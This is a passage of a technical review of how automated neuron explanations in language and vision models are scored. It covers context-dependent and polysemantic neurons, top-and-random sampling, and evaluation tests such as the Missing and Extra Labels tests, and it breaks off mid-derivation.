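Some neurons fire on a token wherever it appears. For these, precision is 1, the token-only explanation's high score is justified, and a longer explanation that adds a context would be wrong. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* has a likely example from layer 5 of the network it studies. The paper compares explanations of this neuron from five prompts. The two with the highest rating both named the token "amy", and one added "regardless of the context". The lowest-rated was "adjectives related to texture", which presumably came from words like "creamy" and "foamy".

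Token neurons seem to be concentrated in the earlier layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many tokens it takes to cover at least 95% of a neuron's activations, focusing on the lower half of the models. It found many neurons there that detect particular tokens, and neurons in larger models took fewer tokens to cover. But coverage is a form of recall. A low count can't distinguish the "don't stop" neuron from one that fires on every "stop", because a single token covers all the activations of either neuron.

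EleutherAI designed a test to distinguish features that respond to a token in any context from those that need a particular context. It selected features with no more than 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. For each of these tokens, it built two scrambled sentences, each containing the token and 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary. It then ran the sentences through the network and the autoencoder and measured the fraction on which the feature still had a non-zero activation. A feature for "stop" in general should still activate, but a feature for "don't stop" should not, because 19 random tokens will almost never put "don't" right before "stop".

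EleutherAI applied this test to a random sample of 1,000 features from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2. It used several cut-offs, and the strictest appears to require that more than 90% of a feature's scrambled sentences activate the feature. A substantial portion of the features in the earlier layers were context-independent, so "the word *stop*" would be the right kind of explanation for them.

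The test is crude. A feature with a single activating token is tested on only two scrambled sentences. Any non-zero activation counts, so a feature that fires weakly on every "stop" and ten times as strongly after "don't" would pass as context-independent. A feature that fires on "stop" except after "don't" would pass too, since random tokens rarely put "don't" before it. These weaknesses mostly make the test overcount context-independent features. But some features may fail to fire only because scrambled text is unlike anything the network normally processes.

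EleutherAI also searched its sample for features with 20 or fewer different *preceding* tokens and found only a handful. Neurons whose context is one fixed word just before the peak token may therefore be fairly unusual, at least among GPT-2 features. The best-known example, the "don't stop" neuron, would probably meet EleutherAI's condition, so it may not be typical. A context can also be a topic, a style or a word several positions back, which a count of preceding tokens would miss.

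Such broad contexts matter even in the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, looked for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the surrounding text. He worked from the network's weights instead of collecting activating texts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, and six of the first-layer heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what each token is. Gibson showed that their combined effect on neuron $j$ is approximately a weighted sum,

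$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot \text{contribution}(j, x_i),$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ depends on how far away token $x_i$ is and the other factor on how much that token raises or lowers the neuron's input. One ordinary text was enough to estimate the constants in the approximation. Listing the tokens with the largest positive and negative contributions then shows which contexts matter to a neuron.

For neuron 704, tokens such as "UK", "London", "favour" and "colour" push in one direction, and tokens such as "mom", "Texas", "favor" and "color" push in the other. The neuron is sensitive to whether the surrounding text is in Commonwealth or American English. An explanation that named only a token would omit this context.

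Gibson reports hundreds of such neurons, but he set the threshold to select at least 100, so the count doesn't estimate how common they are. He also measured their sensitivity with the current token fixed at "the". Context can shift a neuron's input without changing whether it fires, so some of the neurons he calls context-sensitive may still fire on their usual tokens in any context. His finding is compatible with EleutherAI's, which concerns sparse-autoencoder features in other layers. Together, the two findings suggest that a token-only explanation is more plausible for a neuron in an early layer, but not certain.

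When a word is common, its frequency can help the score distinguish a token-only explanation from the correct one, even if the context is as broad as a variety of English. Suppose a neuron fired on "the" only in Commonwealth English, that one token in 20 is "the", and that a tenth of all text is Commonwealth. The five top texts would contain about 16 firings. If the five random texts were all American, they would contain about 16 occurrences of "the" on which the neuron didn't fire, and the token-only explanation would score about 0.70. That is well above the 0.31 it would score over all text, but well below the correct explanation's 1.

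### Experiments that compare token-only and fuller explanations

No documented experiment appears to compare the simulation scores of token-only and fuller explanations for the same set of context-dependent neurons, though a few come close. Such a comparison would show how often the score fails to distinguish the two kinds of explanation and how often it ranks them in the wrong order.

The closest baselines are a token-based set in the 2023 OpenAI work, which Bills and colleagues credit to Dan Mossing. Atkinson and Feucht describe two of them. The first is a lookup table, rather than an explanation in words, that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and uses it as the prediction. The second is an explanation that GPT-4 wrote from the top entries in that table, without seeing any context.

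The lookup table is useful because it sets a ceiling. On the text that supplies the averages, no prediction that depends on the token alone can have a higher correlation with the real activations than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the per-token averages}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}} .$$

For the all-or-nothing "stop" neuron, the table predicts a tenth of the full activation on every "stop". It scores 0.32, the same as the token-only explanation, because rescaling the predictions doesn't change the correlation. An explanation that clearly beats the table must be using context. If the table scores poorly on a neuron, the neuron is either context-dependent or noisy. Mossing compared neurons with token baselines and found many of the project's less trivial ones this way, including neurons that respond to similes.

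Atkinson and Feucht describe a plot that compares both baselines with the main method by layer. Scores are generally low and fall in later layers. Because each layer mixes neurons that the token alone can explain with neurons that also depend on context, the plot can't show whether GPT-4's explanation of the table scored higher than its ordinary explanation on a neuron like "don't stop".

*Neuron to Graph* compares token-only and contextual predictions on the same neurons, using precision and recall instead of correlation. Its token lookup predicts that a neuron will fire on any token that has ever activated it. Its n-gram lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match. The paper's own method, N2G, came close to the token lookup's recall with substantially better precision, and the n-gram lookup was significantly more precise than N2G. Each false positive from the token lookup is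 a token that activated the neuron in one text but not in another, so these inactive occurrences were common enough in the tests to noticeably lower its precision. However, some of those tokens may have activated the neuron only once and weakly, so the result isn't specific to the highest-activating tokens.

In a third experiment, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compared five prompts for GPT-4 as the explainer, using neuron puzzles that Bills and colleagues had devised with known correct answers. The answer to one puzzle is language about something being stopped or prevented, but only when that language is negated. The original prompt failed on all three attempts, with explanations such as "verbs related to cessation or stopping". Another prompt also failed three times, with "sentences containing the word 'stop' or variants of it". The other three prompts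 each succeeded all three times.

The explainer identified the negation with three prompts and missed it with two. But the explanations were judged against the known answer, not by simulating activations, so it is unclear whether the simulation score would have been higher for the explanations that included the negation.

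## Neurons with more than one meaning

Some neurons, called polysemantic, fire on things that seem to have nothing in common. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found several in ResNet-50. One fires on lipstick and wild boars, another on hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third on clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. An explanation that names only the thing that activates such a neuron most strongly is too narrow.

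The same paper traces these mixtures to linear algebra. A layer can represent a concept as any direction in its activation space, and that direction need not line up with a single neuron. The network's non-linear functions align concepts with individual neurons to some extent, but not enough to remove the mixtures.

The things a neuron fires on may be more related than they look. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a concept can be a coherent unit for a network and still have no natural description in human terms. Bills and colleagues also noted that a neuron might represent many concepts or a single one that people have no word for. The score is the same either way, because an explanation that names only clock faces still misses the locks and the birds.

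### Too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as one that fires when any of several concepts is present. An explanation that names one of them covers a subset of the neuron's firings, so it is too specific. A neuron that fires only on flying birds has the reverse problem, because "bird" covers every firing and many birds that don't activate the neuron. That explanation is too generic. (Their Missing Labels Test checks whether a score notices explanations of the first kind.)

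The explanation "the word *stop*" was too broad for the "don't stop" neuron, but it is too narrow for a neuron that fires on "stop" in any context and, more weakly, on Roman numerals. It covers every "stop" but none of the numerals.

Catching an explanation that is too broad requires hard negatives, such as texts with an ordinary "stop", while catching one that is too narrow requires texts that activate the neuron without containing the peak token. An explanation that ignores half of what activates a neuron could still get a perfect score on a test with plenty of hard negatives.

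An explanation can be too broad and also miss one of the neuron's meanings. Suppose an all-or-nothing neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and also fires on Roman numerals. If the explanation "the word *stop*" has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.25, its correlation score over all text is about 0.16.

### An example with two meanings

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on tokens with meaning A, 3 on tokens with meaning B, and 0 on all others. Both meanings are rare, but B is three times as common as A. If $q$ is the share of tokens with meaning A, the average activation is close to zero and the average squared activation is $(10^2 + 3\cdot 3^2)q = 127q$.

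If the explanation names only A, the simulator predicts 10 on A and 0 elsewhere, which gives

$$r \approx \frac{10\cdot 10\,q}{\sqrt{127q}\,\sqrt{100q}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{127}} \approx 0.89 .$$

If the explanation names both meanings without their strengths, the simulator predicts the same value on both. Taking that value as 1,

$$r \approx \frac{(10 + 3\cdot 3)\,q}{\sqrt{127q}\,\sqrt{4q}} = \frac{19}{2\sqrt{127}} \approx 0.84 .$$

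The table also gives scores on ten short test texts, five of which contain A once each:

| Explanation | Recall | All text | Test texts with no B | Test texts with one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.46 | undefined | 0.13 |
| A and B, equal predictions | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.96 |
| A strongly, B weakly (10 and 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even over all text, the explanation that names only A scores 0.89 while missing three quarters of the active tokens. If the neuron were all-or-nothing, an explanation with the same recall would score 0.5. The score is higher here because correlation gives extra weight to large activations. This is also why the explanation that names only B scores about half as much as the one that names only A, even though it covers three times as many active tokens.

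Changing the example can reverse the wrong ranking while the explanation naming only A still scores high. If B's activation were 4 instead of 3, that explanation would score 0.82 and the one that weights A and B equally would score 0.90. If B's activation stayed at 3 but B were five times as common as A, the order would also reverse, but narrowly, with scores of 0.83 and 0.85. So the score ranks the narrower explanation first only when the second meaning activates the neuron weakly and is not too common.

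Rough estimates of the strengths are enough to correct the ranking. If the simulator predicts 10 on A, any prediction on B between 0 and about 8.2 scores higher than leaving B out. An explanation could be as simple as "fires most strongly on A and less strongly on B."

### How top-and-random sampling hides the weaker meaning

The explainer can write that explanation only if its examples include B. Suppose A occurs 10 times per million tokens and B 30 times. A collection of 50,000 texts of 64 tokens each would then contain about 32 occurrences of A and 96 of B. OpenAI's team drew the explainer's examples from the 20 texts with the highest activations. All 20 would contain A, so the examples would probably not include B.

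The test texts are also unlikely to contain B. All of the top texts contain A, and the five random ones have a 99% chance of containing no B. If the test texts contain no B, an explanation that names only A and one that names both A and B each score 1, because the simulator makes the same predictions from either. An explanation that names only B gets no score, because its predictions are all zero and correlation is undefined for constant predictions.

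On these texts, the narrow explanation scores as well as the fuller one, but no better. It can score higher in two cases. First, if a single B turns up among the random texts, the explanation that names only A loses just 0.01, while the one with equal predictions drops to 0.96. Second, the added detail may be slightly wrong, as with context-dependent neurons. One false firing at full strength would lower the fuller explanation's score to about 0.91.

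The example assumes that A's activations are always higher than B's, which may not be true of real neurons. If two meanings were equally strong and equally common, the five top texts would all show the same meaning only one time in 16. Top-and-random sampling mostly hides meanings that are consistently weaker than the strongest one, so a high score is poor evidence that a neuron has only one meaning.

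### Explaining each meaning separately

Several methods sort a neuron's activating texts into groups and describe each group. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes texts from several high percentiles of the neuron's activations instead of only the top, which gives meanings that activate the neuron less strongly a better chance of appearing. It then groups texts with similar sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) and labels each group. The user chooses the number of groups in advance, so even a neuron with one meaning gets split.

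Texts can be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with why the neuron fired. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) tries to exclude such similarities by taking the vector that enters the neuron's layer at the activating token and multiplying it, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights. Two texts then count as similar if the same parts of the vector activated the neuron. But the method still starts from highly activating examples, so it can't separate a meaning that never appears among them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) has the same limitation. It keeps several of the best candidate labels for a vision neuron and discards those that are nearly the same.

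Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, combine the splitting with a score. They describe a neuron's strongly activating texts as a mixture of groups, one for each meaning, and look for the best explanation of each group. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the most strongly activating texts and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."
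3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and picks the one nearest the centre of each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites that condition for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions in each round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task.

The clustering step groups sentences about the neuron, not the texts themselves. Any meaning that the first step misses is lost for good.

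Liu and colleagues applied this to four layers in each of three open models, using the 200 neurons per layer that fired most often:

| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

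Rewriting raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10. But the version without rewriting also splits the neuron into several meanings, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting helps. Liu and colleagues compare their explanations with single descriptions from an older method only by printing both for five neurons, without scores.

One of the five shows what can go wrong. The older method describes a Llama neuron as firing on the names of particular American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university or state. NeuronScope gives three explanations. The first is a token-only explanation, the token "Rolla" anywhere in a text. The other two are towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Rolla is a university town, and such towns are populated places, so these look like one meaning at three levels of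 breadth.

Splitting can also lose a meaning. In Liu and colleagues' worked example for another neuron, GPT-4o's first explanation is about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, and several overlap. Two, for example, are about the start of a comment in code. The number of explanations is therefore an unreliable count of a neuron's meanings.

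The score is the same Pearson correlation that Bills and colleagues used, but it isn't clear whether this tests the whole neuron. The paper's main formula scores each explanation on the texts in its own group, but an appendix defines the score on a single held-out set of texts and doesn't mention groups.

The two choices give very different results for the neuron with meanings A and B. Suppose it has two perfect explanations, one for each meaning. The first scores 1 on texts that contain A but not B, and the second scores 1 on texts that contain B but not A. The neuron fires less than a third as strongly on the second group, but correlation ignores scale. The average is 1, and it would still be 1 if the method had never found B, because there would be no second group to score.

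Scored separately over all text, the same explanations get 0.89 and 0.46, an average of 0.67, even though between them they cover every firing. (This might partly explain why Llama, with about twice as many explanations per neuron as the other models, has lower scores. If a neuron has five equally strong and equally common meanings, an explanation of one of them can score at most about 0.45 when tested against all five.)

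Neither average measures how well the explanations work together. To measure this, a tester could give the simulator all of them at once, have it predict one activation for each token, and correlate the predictions with the real activations over the neuron's full range. For the example neuron, the correlation would be 1 if the explanations conveyed the relative strengths of A and B, and 0.84 if they didn't.

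### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng do test a single prediction for the whole neuron. They explain a vision neuron with a list of concepts $c_i$ and weights $w_i$, and predict its activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept is present in the image. One ResNet-50 neuron gets 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument", plus a constant. CLIP-Dissect calls this neuron "lobster". The weighted sum includes the wind instruments and also gives them about half the weight of the crustaceans.

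To find the weights, they estimate how likely each concept is to appear in each image, using either the dataset's labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then fit a sparse linear model to the neuron's activations on all the training images, including those with weak activations. Finally, they build a short list one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keep the one that raises the correlation most. They stop at ten concepts, or when the best addition raises the correlation by no more than 0.02.

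In the two-meaning example, this search would find B, because adding it raises the correlation from 0.89 to 1. If B's activation were 1 instead of 3, adding it would raise the score by only 0.015, and the search would stop before including it, even though B would still account for three quarters of the neuron's firings.

One of Oikarinen and Weng's neurons closely resembles the example. It activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. They describe these as two distinct roles, though sled dogs may link them. Methods that look only at the strongest activations miss the animals.

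Oikarinen and Weng correlated the predictions with the real activations on a random fifth of the images (10,000 for ImageNet), so the test covered the neuron's whole range without oversampling the strongest activations. Weighted sums based on SigLIP averaged 0.44 on a network trained to recognise places, compared with 0.22 for CLIP-Dissect. On ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, they averaged 0.22, compared with 0.05 for CLIP-Dissect. The SigLIP sums might have benefited from a simulator of the same family, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test on two networks with a different simulator. The score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30 but remained well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

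Naming more meanings can't be the only reason for the improvement. On ViT-L/32, the sums averaged only 1.5 concepts but scored about four times as high as CLIP-Dissect's single labels. Much of that gain probably comes from choosing concepts that fit the full range of activations. In ResNet-50, where the sums are longer, going from four concepts to five raised the average score from 0.355 to 0.377.

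A weighted sum can describe a neuron that fires on A or B, but not one that fires only when A and B appear together. With one weight for "stop" and another for "don't", it would predict some activation wherever either word appears. It could describe the "don't stop" neuron only if the list of concepts contained "don't stop". This remedy therefore works better for explanations that are too narrow than for ones that are too broad.

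### Separating a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights instead of in the examples that activate it most strongly. A neuron responds when the vector for the current token points in a similar direction to its weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. If $\mathbf{w}$ is a mixture of several directions, vectors close to any of them can activate the neuron. The paper's method, ROTATE, tries to recover those directions.

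It relies on translating a direction into words. Multiplying the direction by the matrix $\mathbf{U}$, which the network uses to turn its last internal vector into predictions, gives a number for every token in the vocabulary. For a direction with one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme values and the rest should be near zero. Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is high in that case. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in another.

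ROTATE starts with $\mathbf{w}$ and turns it into a new direction $\mathbf{v}$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}\mathbf{U})\bigr) + 1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} .$$

The first term rewards a direction with a few extreme tokens, and the rest keeps that direction close to the original weights. The method then hides those tokens and searches again, so it has to find something new. It repeats this 50 times for each weight vector, a number fixed in advance rather than an estimate of how many meanings the neuron has. Runs with different random starting points found much the same directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

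The search uses no text, so it can't miss a weak meaning just because a stronger one fills the top examples. A language model then describes each direction using its 50 top tokens and most strongly activating examples, and another combines these descriptions into one for the neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues didn't use the simulation score to judge the results. They used three other tests:

- **Does each description activate the neuron?** A language model wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions of the sparse-autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights.
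- **Do the descriptions cover the neuron's activations?** They drew 100 texts from the 1,000 that activated the neuron most. For each, a language model had to pick the right description from five, four of which belonged to other neurons. It succeeded 49% to 60% of the time, against 36% to 49% for the autoencoder features and 20% for guessing.
- **Is the combined description better than existing ones?** A language model saw an activating text and two descriptions of the neuron, and chose the one that explained the activation better. The test covered 150 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

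In the third test, on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with descriptions that were written from top-activating texts and selected with a simulator. Another method combined the top 20 texts with the tokens closest to the neuron's weights. ROTATE nearly tied with it on the top 100 texts and did better on the lower-ranked ones. These results would be expected if descriptions based on the strongest examples miss weaker meanings.

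The second test would detect that B was missing from the descriptions. The collection's two million tokens would contain about 20 occurrences of A and 60 of B, so the top 1,000 texts would include nearly all of them. If no description covered B, the language model would have to guess on most of the active texts.

These tests are much weaker at detecting explanations that are too broad. The first test only compares averages, so "the word *stop*" would pass if a language model wrote 40 sentences containing "stop" and four of them activated the "don't stop" neuron at full strength. The third uses only texts that activate the neuron, so a description isn't penalized for mentioning things that don't activate it. In the two-meaning example, a description that named A, B and a list of irrelevant things would still beat one that named only A whenever the text contained B. If the irrelevant things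 were five times as common as A and B together, and the simulator predicted the same activation on everything named, the broad description's correlation over all text would be only 0.34.

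## Whether the correlation or the choice of test texts is at fault

Explanations with very high simulation scores can still be wrong about when a neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed this by testing such explanations on texts chosen to fit them. The fault could lie in the correlation, which gives large activations a great deal of weight, or in top-and-random sampling, which takes half of its test texts from the neuron's strongest activations. If the sampling is at fault, testers can keep the correlation and choose better texts, but that won't be enough if the correlation is at fault.

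### Testing explanations on the texts they describe

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations from Bills and colleagues scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron activates above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no others.

For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences. To find false predictions, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and had it write a sentence around each one. To find missed firings, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so they used a short program instead for explanations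 about spelling.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0, so the correctly paired ones did carry information. But the neurons did not activate on more than a third of the matching strings. Explanations about the form of a word had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

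Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. The simulation score may still be informative in general, because all 300 neurons came from a narrow band at the top of its range, where even a useful score might not predict much.

One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", which scored at least 0.8 even though it leaves out the word "on". The explanation is too broad because it wrongly predicts activation on some weekdays without "on" before them, and too narrow because the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". This is a real case similar to the "don't stop" neuron. Nobody scored an explanation that included "on", so the case shows that the scoring failed to penalise the omission, but it doesn't show that the scoring ranked a worse explanation above a better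 one.

Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced the adjectives in their test sentences with opposites, such as changing "minor turning point" to "major turning point", the neuron fired about as strongly as before. They inspected 100 explanations that missed firings and found at least six that missed opposites like these. Most of the missed firings were on things unrelated to the explanation but related to each other, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

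The precision and recall figures depend on how many sentences of each kind went into the test and on counting any activation above zero as firing, however weak, so they are not estimates for ordinary text. GPT-3.5 also wrote many of the sentences, and Bills and colleagues had warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike the ones used to score them. However, sentences that mention a weekday are not unusual.

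### Low precision and low recall have different causes

Huang and colleagues explain the low precision with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". In their test, about half of the matching sentences would contain "2001", so the precision would be 0.5. As with the silent "stop", simulation scoring would detect the error only if one of its five random texts contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%.

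This argument is about precision, but recall was even lower. This seems odd because EleutherAI and others describe simulation scoring as biased toward recall, so explanations selected for high scores should have high recall.

The results probably differ because the correlation score gives more weight to strong firings, while Huang and colleagues counted every firing equally. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the words its explanation names and 2 on an equal number of other words. The explanation's recall is only 0.5, but its correlation over all text is $10/\sqrt{104}$, or 0.98, so a high score doesn't require an unrepresentative sample. If the neuron instead has the same activation whenever it fires, a precision of 0.5 lowers the correlation over all text to 0.71. A score above 0.8 therefore points to the choice of test texts if precision is low, but could come from the correlation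 itself if recall is low.

Huang and colleagues don't report how strong the missed firings were across the 300 neurons. For the neuron that fires on both minor and major changes, the missed firings were strong, so the correlation's weighting can't account for its explanation's high score. The top texts may have happened to be about small changes, or the simulator may have predicted firing on major changes too.

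### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's output. In their illustration, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The tester runs the model on the same prompt with the year 2000, copies a neuron's activation from that run, and inserts it into the 2023 run. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001.

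They ran tests of this kind for six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each concept and 256 pairs of prompts per task. Changing a single neuron never changed the answer in this way on any task, so the informative comparison is between groups. On most tasks, groups chosen by explanation and simulation score did about as well as random groups, though groups explained as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Groups of neurons that responded strongly to the concept's tokens and weakly to other tokens did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

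This result can't settle whether the correlation or the sampling is at fault, because the simulation score doesn't measure a neuron's influence on the output. The best-performing groups also had an advantage because they were selected using the test inputs themselves. But the result does mean that some neurons influence these concepts, and that the explanations and their scores mostly failed to identify them.

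### Two checks that damage a correct explanation

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of the sampling. They start with a neuron and a correct explanation, written as a list of labels: 1 for each input that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. Then they introduce errors into the labels and check whether the score falls.

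The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

They ran the tests in eight settings. Six used image models, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The labels came from the datasets, so no simulator was involved. For top-and-random sampling, they drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Averaged over the eight settings, these are the shares of neurons for which each score fell:

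| Score | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Correlation, all inputs counted equally | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.83% | 60.26% |

Correlation passes both tests when every input counts equally. With top-and-random sampling, it clearly fails the Extra Labels Test and falls just short of 90% on the Missing Labels Test, although Oikarinen and colleagues list only the Extra Labels result as a failure. On the two GPT-2 models, the score fell for 69% and 75% of neurons when labels were missing, and for 48% and 51% when there were extra labels.

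Two of the eight settings raise the average to 60.26%. They use a collection of bird pictures in which every concept appears on at least 5% of the inputs, and there the score fell for 93% and 94% of neurons. In the other six settings it fell for between 45% and 51%, or about half, which suggests that chance differences between small samples decided the outcome. Adding more false labels hardly helped. When Oikarinen and colleagues tripled the number of labels for one image classifier instead of doubling it, the score fell for 48% of neurons instead of 45%.

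Another version of the Extra Labels Test on ImageNet replaced the random labels with the next broader category in a standard hierarchy of word meanings. Correlation over all inputs still fell for 99.58% of neurons. Correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for 70%, compared with 47% for random labels on the same neurons. This improvement probably comes from hard negatives that entered the sample by accident. Each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the pictures, so at least half of the top 0.2% must come from other classes, which are likely to be closely related.

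### Why the rare neurons fail

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on imaginary all-or-nothing neurons whose activations match their explanations perfectly. With top-and-random sampling, the Extra Labels Test lowered the score in only 43.64% of trials. That figure is an average over five firing frequencies, and the results differ widely between them.

A short calculation reproduces these results. If the neuron fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels puts false labels on an equal share of inputs. The neuron nearly always fires on the 25 top inputs, so the score can fall only if at least one of the 25 random inputs has a false label. The probability of this is $1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$.

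| Share of inputs on which the neuron fires | Calculated chance of a false label in the random half | Share of trials in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

This is the argument Huang and colleagues made about "2001", but with 25 random inputs instead of five. Oikarinen and colleagues connect the two results. They write that oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall, and that this is why explanations with very high simulation scores had fairly low F1 scores. Their account explains the precision of 0.64 better than the recall of 0.50.

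OpenAI's procedure is somewhat less lenient than the imitation. Its ten texts contain 640 tokens. If false labels are placed randomly, the chance that the texts include at least one is 47% for a neuron that fires on one token in 1,000, but only 6% for one that fires on one token in 10,000. Most sparse-autoencoder features are active on less than 0.1% of the data.

The comparison also changes both how the inputs are chosen and how many are used, since top-and-random scoring used 50 inputs and the ordinary correlation used the whole dataset. Fifty inputs drawn uniformly would be no better, because a rare neuron would usually not fire on any of them. Including the top-activating inputs does no harm as long as the random half is large enough to include inputs where the explanation is wrong, but 25 random inputs, or five random texts, are far too few.

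### Neurons whose function is known

Neurons in the last layer of a classifier have a known function because training assigns each one to a class. A language model's output neurons also have known functions, since each predicts one token. Oikarinen and colleagues paired each of these neurons with every candidate explanation, scored all the pairs, and ranked them together. They then measured how consistently correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores close to 0.

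| Neurons and candidate explanations | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |
| The same, plus 400 broader categories | 0.9399 | 0.4365 |
| GPT-2 Small, 500 common tokens | 0.9918 | 0.6705 |
| GPT-2 XL, 500 common tokens | 0.9986 | 0.7695 |
| Average over all ten settings | 0.8765 | 0.6606 |

The first two rows show that the sampling makes no difference when the candidates are separate classes, such as different breeds of dog. When the list also includes categories that contain those classes, top-and-random sampling loses more than half of its accuracy. Recall also falls, from 0.9989 to 0.0832, while correlation over all inputs loses only a little. So top-and-random sampling works when the wrong explanations are about something else, but fails when they are broader or narrower versions of the right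 one, as a token-only explanation is.

Broader candidates can't fully explain why top-and-random sampling did worse, because it also did worse on the GPT-2 lists, which contained only single tokens. Scores from 50 inputs are noisy, and ranking all pairs together also penalises a score whose scale varies from neuron to neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers usually want to explain.

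Chen compares scores for 49 hidden features on two kinds of text, with Jev as the simulator. One kind comes from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, which stores activating examples as 17-token excerpts with the feature's strongest activation always in the middle. The other is natural stretches of text. Of the 49 features, 44 scored higher on the excerpts, but the two kinds of text differed in length and composition as well as in where the peak fell, so the cause isn't certain. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, so the choice of texts changed the level of the scores more than the order of the features. This correlation doesn't show whether the choice of texts affects which of two explanations of the same feature scores higher.

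### What random deletion cannot detect

Passing both tests seems to clear the correlation. For the Missing Labels Test, however, the result follows almost entirely from algebra. When firing is rare, the correlation between a neuron's activations and a set of labels is approximately

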